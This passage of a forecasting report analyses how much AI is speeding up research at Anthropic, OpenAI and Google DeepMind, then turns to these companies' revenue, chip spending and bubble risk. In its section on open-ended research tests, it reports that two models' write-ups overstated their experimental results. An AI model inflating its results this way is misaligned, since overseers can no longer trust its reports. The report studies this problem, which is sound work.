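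- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. That is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but there are two reasons for doubt. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, while the policy's comparison is with the fastest sustained rate. Also, if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace, 1.7 falls short.

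Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 makes no practical difference to research, but it can determine which rules a company has to follow.

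### Why doubled progress needs far more than doubled labor

Cotra argues that AI must have sped up researchers by far more than it sped up progress. This argument rests on a three-step calculation that estimates the labor uplift Anthropic would need, meaning how many times faster AI makes people's work.

The first step separates the two parts of effective compute, training computation and algorithmic progress. Suppose that in a normal year training computation doubles *c* times and algorithms improve by *a* doublings. To make the total grow *s* times as fast while computation grows as before, algorithms must improve *m* times as fast, where

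*s* × (*c* + *a*) = *c* + *m* × *a*

*m* = *s* + (*s* − 1) × *c* ÷ *a*

Doubling overall progress requires *m* = 2.5 if algorithms normally contribute twice as much as computation, or *m* = 3 if the two contribute equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Next, she treats researchers' labor and the computing power for experiments as equally important to finding better algorithms:

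*m* = √(*L* × *E*)

Here *L* is the labor uplift, and *E* is the computing power researchers have for experiments divided by what they would have had on the old trend. If *E* is 1, then *L* = *m*², so labor uplift must be between 4 and 9.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, and it can't hire people any faster to make up for that. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic now needs a labor uplift of about 10, though she says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

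An uplift of 10 means that research moves as fast as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, for thinking, reading and meetings as well as for writing code. Having ten times as many researchers would speed up research less, because they would duplicate work and wait for one another.

### Testing the assumptions

Small changes to Cotra's assumptions make a large difference. The next table starts from *m* = 2.5 and changes one assumption at a time.

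| Assumption | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, experiment computing power on its old trend | 6.3 |
| AI causes 80% of the doubling, so *s* = 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Labor has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms halve costs every eight months, so *m* = 3.3 | 11 |
| Company also doubles experiment computing power relative to trend | 3.1 |
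| Experiment computing power grows in step with labor uplift | 2.5 |
| Ideas get harder, after three months at the faster pace | 12 |
| Ideas get harder, after six months at the faster pace | 24 |

The fourth row uses the growth rates that Shah and colleagues assumed at Google DeepMind. Nobody knows the rate for algorithms well. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may also come from better data, or from a few innovations that pay off mainly in very large training runs. If it comes from those innovations, adding computation also increases the apparent gain from algorithms, and the two can't be separated as cleanly as Cotra's first step requires.

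The last two rows assume that a company normally doubles its staff and triples its computing power for experiments each year, and that this growth just offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. After six months at 2.5 times the normal pace, the company has made 15 months of normal progress. It faces problems that would otherwise have come nine months later, when it would have had about 1.7 times the staff and 2.3 times the computing power. If labor alone has to make up for both shortfalls, the required uplift is almost four times as large.

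An uplift of 24 is hard to believe, which suggests that labor wasn't the only cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quantifies his objection that Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Using weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration, so AI's share is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

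His calculation probably overstates the contribution of computing power. Extra chips for experiments must be bought or diverted from other uses, such as training and serving customers, so their cost rises as a company uses more of them. If the extra chips were worth using only because AI let people run more experiments, some of their contribution should be attributed to AI. But his objection matters a great deal for forecasts, because a company can't increase the share of its chips that it uses for experiments beyond 100%.

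### How much faster researchers really are

Code gives a separate estimate of labor uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, asks what that implies for research as a whole. In the simplest version of his model,

*U* = *M*^β

where *U* is the researcher's uplift, *M* is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive.

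The uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about whether more code can replace a researcher's other work or is useful only alongside it. If code is useful only alongside other work, an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made coding far faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, the rise comes partly from people spending more of their day on code, so AI has sped up coding itself by less.

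The evidence is weaker on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people ask for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5 as of July, but it falls to around 2 if AI-written code is about 1.8 times as long as human code would be.

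Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March survey, the median reported increase in output was fourfold, and in informal Slack polls in October, the average was about twelvefold with the most capable internal model. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of 10. But staff answered the October polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. People also judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

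It isn't always clear what people mean by "4x", either. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a useful test: would Anthropic be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in one? He thought a fourfold uplift in this sense was very unlikely.

Under Kwa's formula, a tenfold uplift requires the work AI helps with to go 18 times as fast if AI gives no help with a fifth of a researcher's work, and 100 times as fast if it gives no help with half. Agents at OpenAI still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, so a tenfold uplift is unlikely there, and Anthropic would need far better agents to reach it.

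A randomized experiment gives more reliable evidence, though on only one task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment didn't include people working without AI, so the total speed-up from AI could be much larger. But a script's running time is very easy to measure, and AI helps most on tasks of that sort.

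These results suggest that uplift at Anthropic in October was more likely about 3 to 6 than 10. With uplift in that range, progress could still have doubled if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

In October, Google found no significant acceleration across its whole research process. That is consistent with its internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

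Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements may be true. AI could be helping a great deal with some parts of the work while the whole process speeds up too little to detect, or the help could have grown since the company collected its October data. But an interview that promotes a company's products is weaker evidence than a safety report backed by data.

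OpenAI publishes a lot about how its researchers use AI, but its September account includes no estimate of how much faster its models are improving. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top 10% of users were using more than $7,000. The research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

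Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available computing power had grown significantly, so agents weren't the only possible cause. Fewer people were asking other teams for technical help. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their sessions for helping researchers with failing experiments, and one team ended its sessions.

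If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of a researcher's, these figures would mean about four times as much labor as before. Agents work faster than people on the tasks they can do, which would raise that estimate, but they also fail often and duplicate one another's work. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

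The three companies disagree partly because their findings rest on different measures. METR compared growth rates on an index, Google assessed its whole research process, and OpenAI counted activity. Google's finding is also consistent with a modest speed-up. Even with access to Anthropic's internal scores, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its method, so a company whose research had sped up by 20% might easily see a steady trend.

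Part of the difference is probably real. Anthropic's models have been stronger in software than OpenAI's, and AI helps researchers most with software. Staff can also use new models well before the public can, so the company with the best internal model gets the most help, whatever its released models can do. Anthropic's 1.9 is therefore a poor estimate for the industry. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is better, though it mixes companies that may be speeding up with others that aren't.

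### Tests on open-ended research

Direct tests show more clearly which parts of research AI can do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on October 7, 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that had already seen the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

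The comparison is somewhat harsh because it includes a method that people published because it worked, but not the many ideas that other researchers tried and dropped. A typical researcher given the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The overstated write-ups are more worrying for automating research. When a model can't tell a small improvement from a large one, a person has to check its results, and that person's time limits how many results a company can use.

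Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the results fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI had made implementing ideas much faster but could not yet do the most important work alone.

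*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tested a narrower skill and reached a more favorable result. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill made little difference. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has been doubling about every three months, the trend that Hall and Myers cite, so the best model of December 2025 was at roughly a quarter of the top experts' level.

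This is the most important of the three tests for forecasts because computing power for experiments is the main thing that better labor can't replace. A model that needs fewer experiments lets a developer make more progress with the same chips. If the 2.3-fold gain applied to all of a developer's experiments, algorithms would improve about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3) even with no labor uplift. The labor uplift needed to double overall progress would fall from 6.3-fold to 2.7-fold.

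A developer would probably see a smaller gain than the one in the test. Its researchers may be better than the recruited experts, and they know their own systems well, whereas the experts had to learn each task from scratch. The research questions had also been chosen in advance. But in the test, AI sped up other parts of the research as well as the programming.

AI now looks better than most experts at working out how to answer a given research question, but much worse at inventing a major new method. A company can double its rate of progress with such AI because its people can still invent the methods. It is much less clear that the company could do without those people, as the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires.

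### Whether the acceleration can compound

A one-time gain in labor uplift speeds up research, but the speedup fades as ideas get harder to find. The company in the earlier example normally doubles its staff and triples its experiment computing power each year. If its labor uplift reached 12 and then stopped rising, algorithmic progress would fall from 2.5 times the old pace to about 1.4 times within nine months.

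To hold the pace of algorithmic improvement at 2.5 times the old pace through labor alone, uplift would have to grow about 15-fold a year, doubling roughly every three months. The evidence suggests slower growth. Anthropic staff's self-reported uplift rose from 4 to 12 between March and October, doubling every four and a half months. The 1.8-fold gain in METR's experiment came from models released about four months apart, which implies a similar rate. Growth at that rate would keep algorithms improving at about twice the old pace, but the speedup would not compound.

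Savings on experiments could change this. If efficiency in using chips really doubles every three months across a company's research, that and rising labor uplift would together more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress would speed up each month. But both doubling times come from small samples and might not last. Researchers can eliminate only so many wasted experiments, and some questions about large models can be settled only by training a large model.

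*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR may have seen no bottleneck because Anthropic can keep adding computing power for experiments, in which case the limit is how much it can afford. Kwa estimates that tripling computing power each year, as developers have been doing, raises research input by about 1.6 times a year even without help from AI.

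Full automation would remove a different limit, the time people have to choose research questions and check results. That time becomes scarcer as everything else speeds up. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. That share grew fast up to August, but its growth may slow because companies automate the easiest tasks first. The last tasks are likely to include invention, where Epoch AI's test found models weakest.

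Developers could also choose to stop. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI published its September data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that restricting a single model would do little to slow research. After the company limited GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments, the number of chips its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But they used more chips on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

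## Revenue, investment and computing power

More chips for experiments may account for much of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Developers pay for chips with money from customers and from investors who expect many more customers later. Revenue therefore matters to the AGI dates both as a measure of how useful people find AI and as a source of funding for the computing power on which the other trends depend. A developer could do well by one standard and badly by the other, for instance by building an excellent model and then running out of money.

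### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic published its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first half of the year, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the next three months. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cites a draft prospectus that showed revenue growing twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion.

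OpenAI is still private, so most of its financial figures come from people who have seen its accounts and spoken to reporters. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives its 2025 revenue, and the investor Tunguz (2026) puts its 2024 revenue at about $4 billion. The quarterly figures come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, a Chinese financial site, 2026).

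| Period | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $4 billion | About $0.4 billion |
| 2025 | $13 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| July–September 2025 | About $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |

If each company brought in revenue at last summer's rate for a full year, OpenAI would make 10 times its 2024 revenue and Anthropic almost 180 times its own.

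AI companies most often quote run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. At a fast-growing company, this figure is much higher than revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with run-rate revenue of about $9 billion, roughly twice what it had earned that year.

Run-rate figures can also be unreliable. In late September Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. If it had climbed steadily from $41 billion to $70 billion, OpenAI would have brought in almost $14 billion over the quarter, but it brought in $10 billion. The $50 billion that 金融界 gives for the end of September fits much better, as does the just over $40 billion for mid-August in PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore,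 2026) reports that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products, so its run rate is partly a forecast.

The two companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys $1 of AI through a cloud company, OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents, while Anthropic records the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic counted only 20 cents of each of those dollars, its third-quarter revenue would be about $10 billion, the same as OpenAI's, instead of $17 billion. This correction is rough because the actual shares vary from deal to deal.

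Adding up the revenue of model makers and cloud companies overstates what customers spend on AI, because it counts some of the money twice. A cloud company may record a commission on a sale that Anthropic has already recorded in full. Anthropic then spends part of the money renting computers, and the cloud company records that as revenue too.

Growth has slowed recently at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The *Journal* partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model ranked first among those tested on GDPx's professional tasks. Customers may have preferred a rival's model or a cheaper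 one, so one company's flat sales are weak evidence about the pace of AI progress.

### Forecasts have mostly been too low

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 revenue | $11.6 billion | $13 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue, base case | About $2 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| *AI 2027*, leading company's run rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
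| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| OpenAI, run rate in November 2026 | About $62 billion | About $50 billion |

Palazzolo and Efrati recalled in summer 2025, in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, that Anthropic's base case for that year had looked wild when the company first made it. Its projection for the second quarter of 2026, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, was much more accurate. Outsiders did no better than the companies. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that participants in a forecasting survey for 2025 underestimated the developers' combined revenue by about half. The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was nearly right, but its date for investors valuing a leading developer at $500 billion was four months too early.

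OpenAI's November shortfall is the only clear miss on the low side, and it is the most recent. Anthropic told investors in November 2025 to expect $70 billion of revenue in 2028, but by August 2026 its bankers were suggesting $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Live in the Future (2026), which cites Reuters. Even the higher figure would require revenue to grow only about 1.7-fold a year from last summer's level.

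### Forecasting automated coding from revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used revenue to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. Revenue is easier to observe than the time horizons and coding uplift it used in its other forecasts.

The forecasters began by comparing the leading developer's run-rate revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, which gives

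revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

They then guessed how much the leading developer would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. The formula converts that revenue into an ECI score, and their model of AI progress estimates when AI will reach that score. This is better than extrapolating revenue over time, because the model can account for slower data center construction or for AI speeding up research.

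In August the index was rising by 15 points a year, so the formula implied that revenue would grow tenfold each year, in line with Anthropic's track record. The forecasters expected growth to slow and assumed a five- to sevenfold annual increase. If Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate held for a year, its revenue would grow 4.6-fold, a little below their range.

The target revenue is the weakest part. One reply in the discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update suggests looking for the point at which AI coding is about to earn more than all software engineers combined. If there are 25 million engineers earning $40,000 on average, their combined pay is $1 trillion a year, about 15 times the $65 billion run rate Anthropic had reached in July. Revenue growing sixfold a year from that level would reach $1 trillion in 18 months, in early 2028. A target of $300 billion would move the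 date to mid-2027, and a target of $3 trillion would move it to autumn 2028.

A tenfold error in the target thus moves the date by only about 15 months if growth stays that fast, but by more than two years if growth is threefold.

The forecasters also admit that revenue depends on more than ability, including how many chips a company reserves for customers and how much it charges above cost. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with ECI. Another problem with the method is that the leading developer by revenue changed from OpenAI in 2025 to Anthropic in 2026, and some of the apparent growth between them comes from Anthropic counting cloud sales in full. The forecasters gave more weight to their estimates of coding uplift, which seems right.

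### From a thousandth of the world economy to a tenth

OpenAI's $50 billion run rate and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a year, come to about $118 billion. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the two companies' sales are about 0.1% of it. They would have to grow tenfold to reach 1% and a hundredfold to reach 10%. The time this takes is

years = log(growth needed) ÷ log(growth per year)

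Their combined revenue last summer was about five times that of a year earlier. At that rate, tenfold growth takes 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5) and hundredfold growth takes 2.9 years. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* calls even a slower extrapolation of threefold growth a year naive. The next table starts from December 2026 and ignores growth in the rest of the economy.

| Revenue growth | Reaches 1% of world output | Reaches 10% |
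|---|---|---|
| Fivefold every year | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Threefold every year | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Twofold every year | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| Fivefold in the first year, then half as many doublings each year | Late 2028 | Never |

In the last row, revenue starts growing at the present pace but can never exceed 25 times its starting level, so it levels off at about 2.5% of world output. Revenue could follow the top row almost exactly through 2027 and still differ greatly from it in 2030.

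Growth usually slows as companies get bigger, because the keenest customers buy first and each further doubling has to come from less interested ones. Rivals also cut prices. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and without them its revenue would have grown by 52% rather than 47%. AI companies have avoided this slowdown for unusually long. The essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that companies already earning billions almost never more than double their revenue in a year, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. But it also warns against extrapolating from the best quarter. Anthropic's run rate tripled in early 2026, and three more quarters like that would have taken it to about $800 billion. The actual run rate was about $68 billion by the third quarter.

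Companies can pay for today's AI out of their software budgets, but those budgets couldn't cover AI revenue of $12 trillion, or 10% of world output. Workers earn roughly half of world output, so $12 trillion is about a fifth of everything people earn from work. AI companies could collect that much only if their systems did a large share of the world's jobs or made people far more productive.

### Paying for the chips

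Shah and colleagues expected the computation used in the largest training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, but growth may already have fallen behind that rate. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, which they called extremely uncertain, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Developers' total computing power had kept growing roughly as *AI 2027* predicted. Models still improved quickly, so developers were probably getting more from the chips they used for reinforcement learning, experiments and answering customers' queries.

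The large cloud companies were on course to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. That is about six times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue. Anthropic's commitments give some idea of the scale of spending from 2027 on. The draft prospectus that Mills cites listed $518 billion of future obligations for computing and infrastructure. By November, Nolan reports, the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly for the same purposes. Spread evenly over seven years, that would be $128 billion a year, nearly twice Anthropic's current revenue.

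Spending can't grow at this pace for long. If developers tripled their total computing power every year while its cost per unit fell by a third annually, their spending would double each year, from $700 billion in 2026 to $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $5.6 trillion in 2029, which is nearly 5% of world output. If the two developers' revenue tripled every year, it wouldn't catch up with that spending until 2031, and investors and lenders would have to cover the difference. Growth in computing power is therefore likely to slow around 2028 unless revenue grows much faster or chips get much cheaper.

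OpenAI is already finding it harder to raise money. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion left, enough for almost three years at that rate. But it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target and the valuation it sought. Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share offering in November raised another $81 billion.

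The supply of computing power also limits how much developers can buy. A data center needs processors, memory chips and electricity together, so a shortage of any one of them can leave the others idle. Anthropic's accounts suggest that supply is already tight. Its operating costs rose 65% in the third quarter, and the company mainly blamed computing power bought on short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Extra revenue in 2027 would mostly pay for data centers that open in 2029 or later.

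### If computing power grows more slowly from 2028

At Shah and colleagues' growth rates, added computation multiplies effective compute by 4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. If growth in computation slowed to 1.5-fold a year at the start of 2028 and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year and double about 60% as often as before.

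Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need chips to test ideas. If staff still doubled each year but computing power for experiments grew 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, Cotra's equal weights for labor and computing power imply that algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 61% of its old pace. Effective compute would then grow only 2.8-fold a year, with about 43% as many doublings per year as before.

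The next table shows how this would change the date when AI reaches a 2,000-hour time horizon, if horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and their growth then slows in proportion to effective compute.

| 50% horizon in November 2026 | No slowdown | Computation slows | Computation and algorithms slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Mid-2028 | Around the start of 2029 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 hours | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | Early 2032 |

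The last column is somewhat too pessimistic because algorithmic progress would slow gradually rather than all at once. It also leaves out any help from AI with research, which could make up for part of the loss, though a company short of chips would have fewer to run AI researchers on.

With such a slowdown, the ECI would still rise by 6 to 9 points a year instead of 15, about as fast as it did before 2024. The delay would be less than a year if AI can already complete week-long tasks half the time, and one to two years or more if OpenAI's internal data are a better guide. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project said in August that the project's computing-power estimates dated from December 2025 and that he now expected more investment, so the slowdown could come later than the project's model assumes.

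### The case that AI is a bubble

Skeptics think investors have paid for profits that will never come. Their best example is OpenAI, which spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Landymore gives $13.5 billion, perhaps because that figure includes costs that the adjusted one leaves out. Relative to revenue, OpenAI's loss had fallen from about 150% in the previous quarter, but each additional dollar of revenue still came with about $1.24 of additional cost.

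Anthropic's accounts, by contrast, indicate that a developer can sell advanced AI for about what it costs to make and run, even while growing very fast. Of the company's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, because notes that investors can exchange for shares had risen in value. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

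Some of the demand for chips may be circular. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Longterm Wiki lists this arrangement as a reason for doubt, along with a finding that 95% of businesses get no return from AI. Circular deals can make demand for chips look higher than it is, and can make a fall in share prices more dangerous because the companies depend on each other. However, OpenAI also has more than 100 million paying users, which circular deals don't explain.

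Weak productivity figures are not yet strong evidence either way. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic about 0.1% of world output. If every dollar they paid brought them three dollars of benefit, world output would be about 0.3% higher, which economists could easily miss among normal economic fluctuations. If spending reached 1% of world output, the same return would be hard to overlook, so the productivity figures for 2028 or 2029 should be much more informative.

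AI companies' valuations are as high relative to sales as internet companies' were in the internet bubble. In October 1999, 199 internet companies were worth $450 billion, or 21 times their $21 billion in sales, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its share offering was 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI is seeking 25 times. These valuations make sense only if sales keep growing for years. Fortune also quotes the usual reply to the comparison, that today's AI companies have substantial revenue and not just users, which is a fair point about their size but doesn't justify the price.

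If prices do collapse, the damage to AI progress will depend on what happens to the chips. The internet kept spreading after its bubble burst in 2000, partly over cables that bankrupt companies had laid. Existing data centers would likewise keep running under new owners, perhaps charging less, and researchers could keep improving algorithms. But the larger data centers planned for 2029 and 2030 might never open.

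### Revenue and the AGI dates

Strong revenue is good evidence that AI does work people value, but much weaker evidence of how close AI is to any developer's definition of AGI. Epoch AI argues that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have barely begun to use them. It thinks that if sales tripled over the next year and progress then stopped in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Weak revenue wouldn't show that AGI was far off either, since a company might keep its best model for its own research or have too few chips to sell much access to it.

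Developers also benefit from predicting early AGI dates. Anthropic told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, about a quarter of world output. AI could earn that much only if it did a very large share of paid work. An investor who expects AGI by 2028 will pay more for the shares than one who expects it in 2045. Early dates also help companies recruit staff and persuade governments to approve power plants quickly.

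Yet the bankers' forecast for Anthropic looks surprisingly low given its chief executive's dates for powerful AI. Amodei's latest range is mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the company could be selling such AI for at least half of 2028. Its bankers expect $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue that year, less than 1% of the market the company describes. They may be cautious because a missed forecast would be embarrassing, or they may think that customers will be slow to adopt powerful AI and that chips will be scarce. Investors can find this forecast plausible without believing that AGI will arrive by 2028.

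Developers' financial interest is a reason to check their forecasts against other evidence, but it doesn't make the forecasts false. They had the same reason to exaggerate their revenue forecasts for 2025, which turned out too low. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that some company researchers they respect predict automated AI research even sooner than their own team does. These researchers reportedly say so in private as well as in public, which makes a sales pitch less likely, though many of them presumably own shares. The AI Futures Project gives such predictions a little weight and notes that many other researchers expect automation to take longer.
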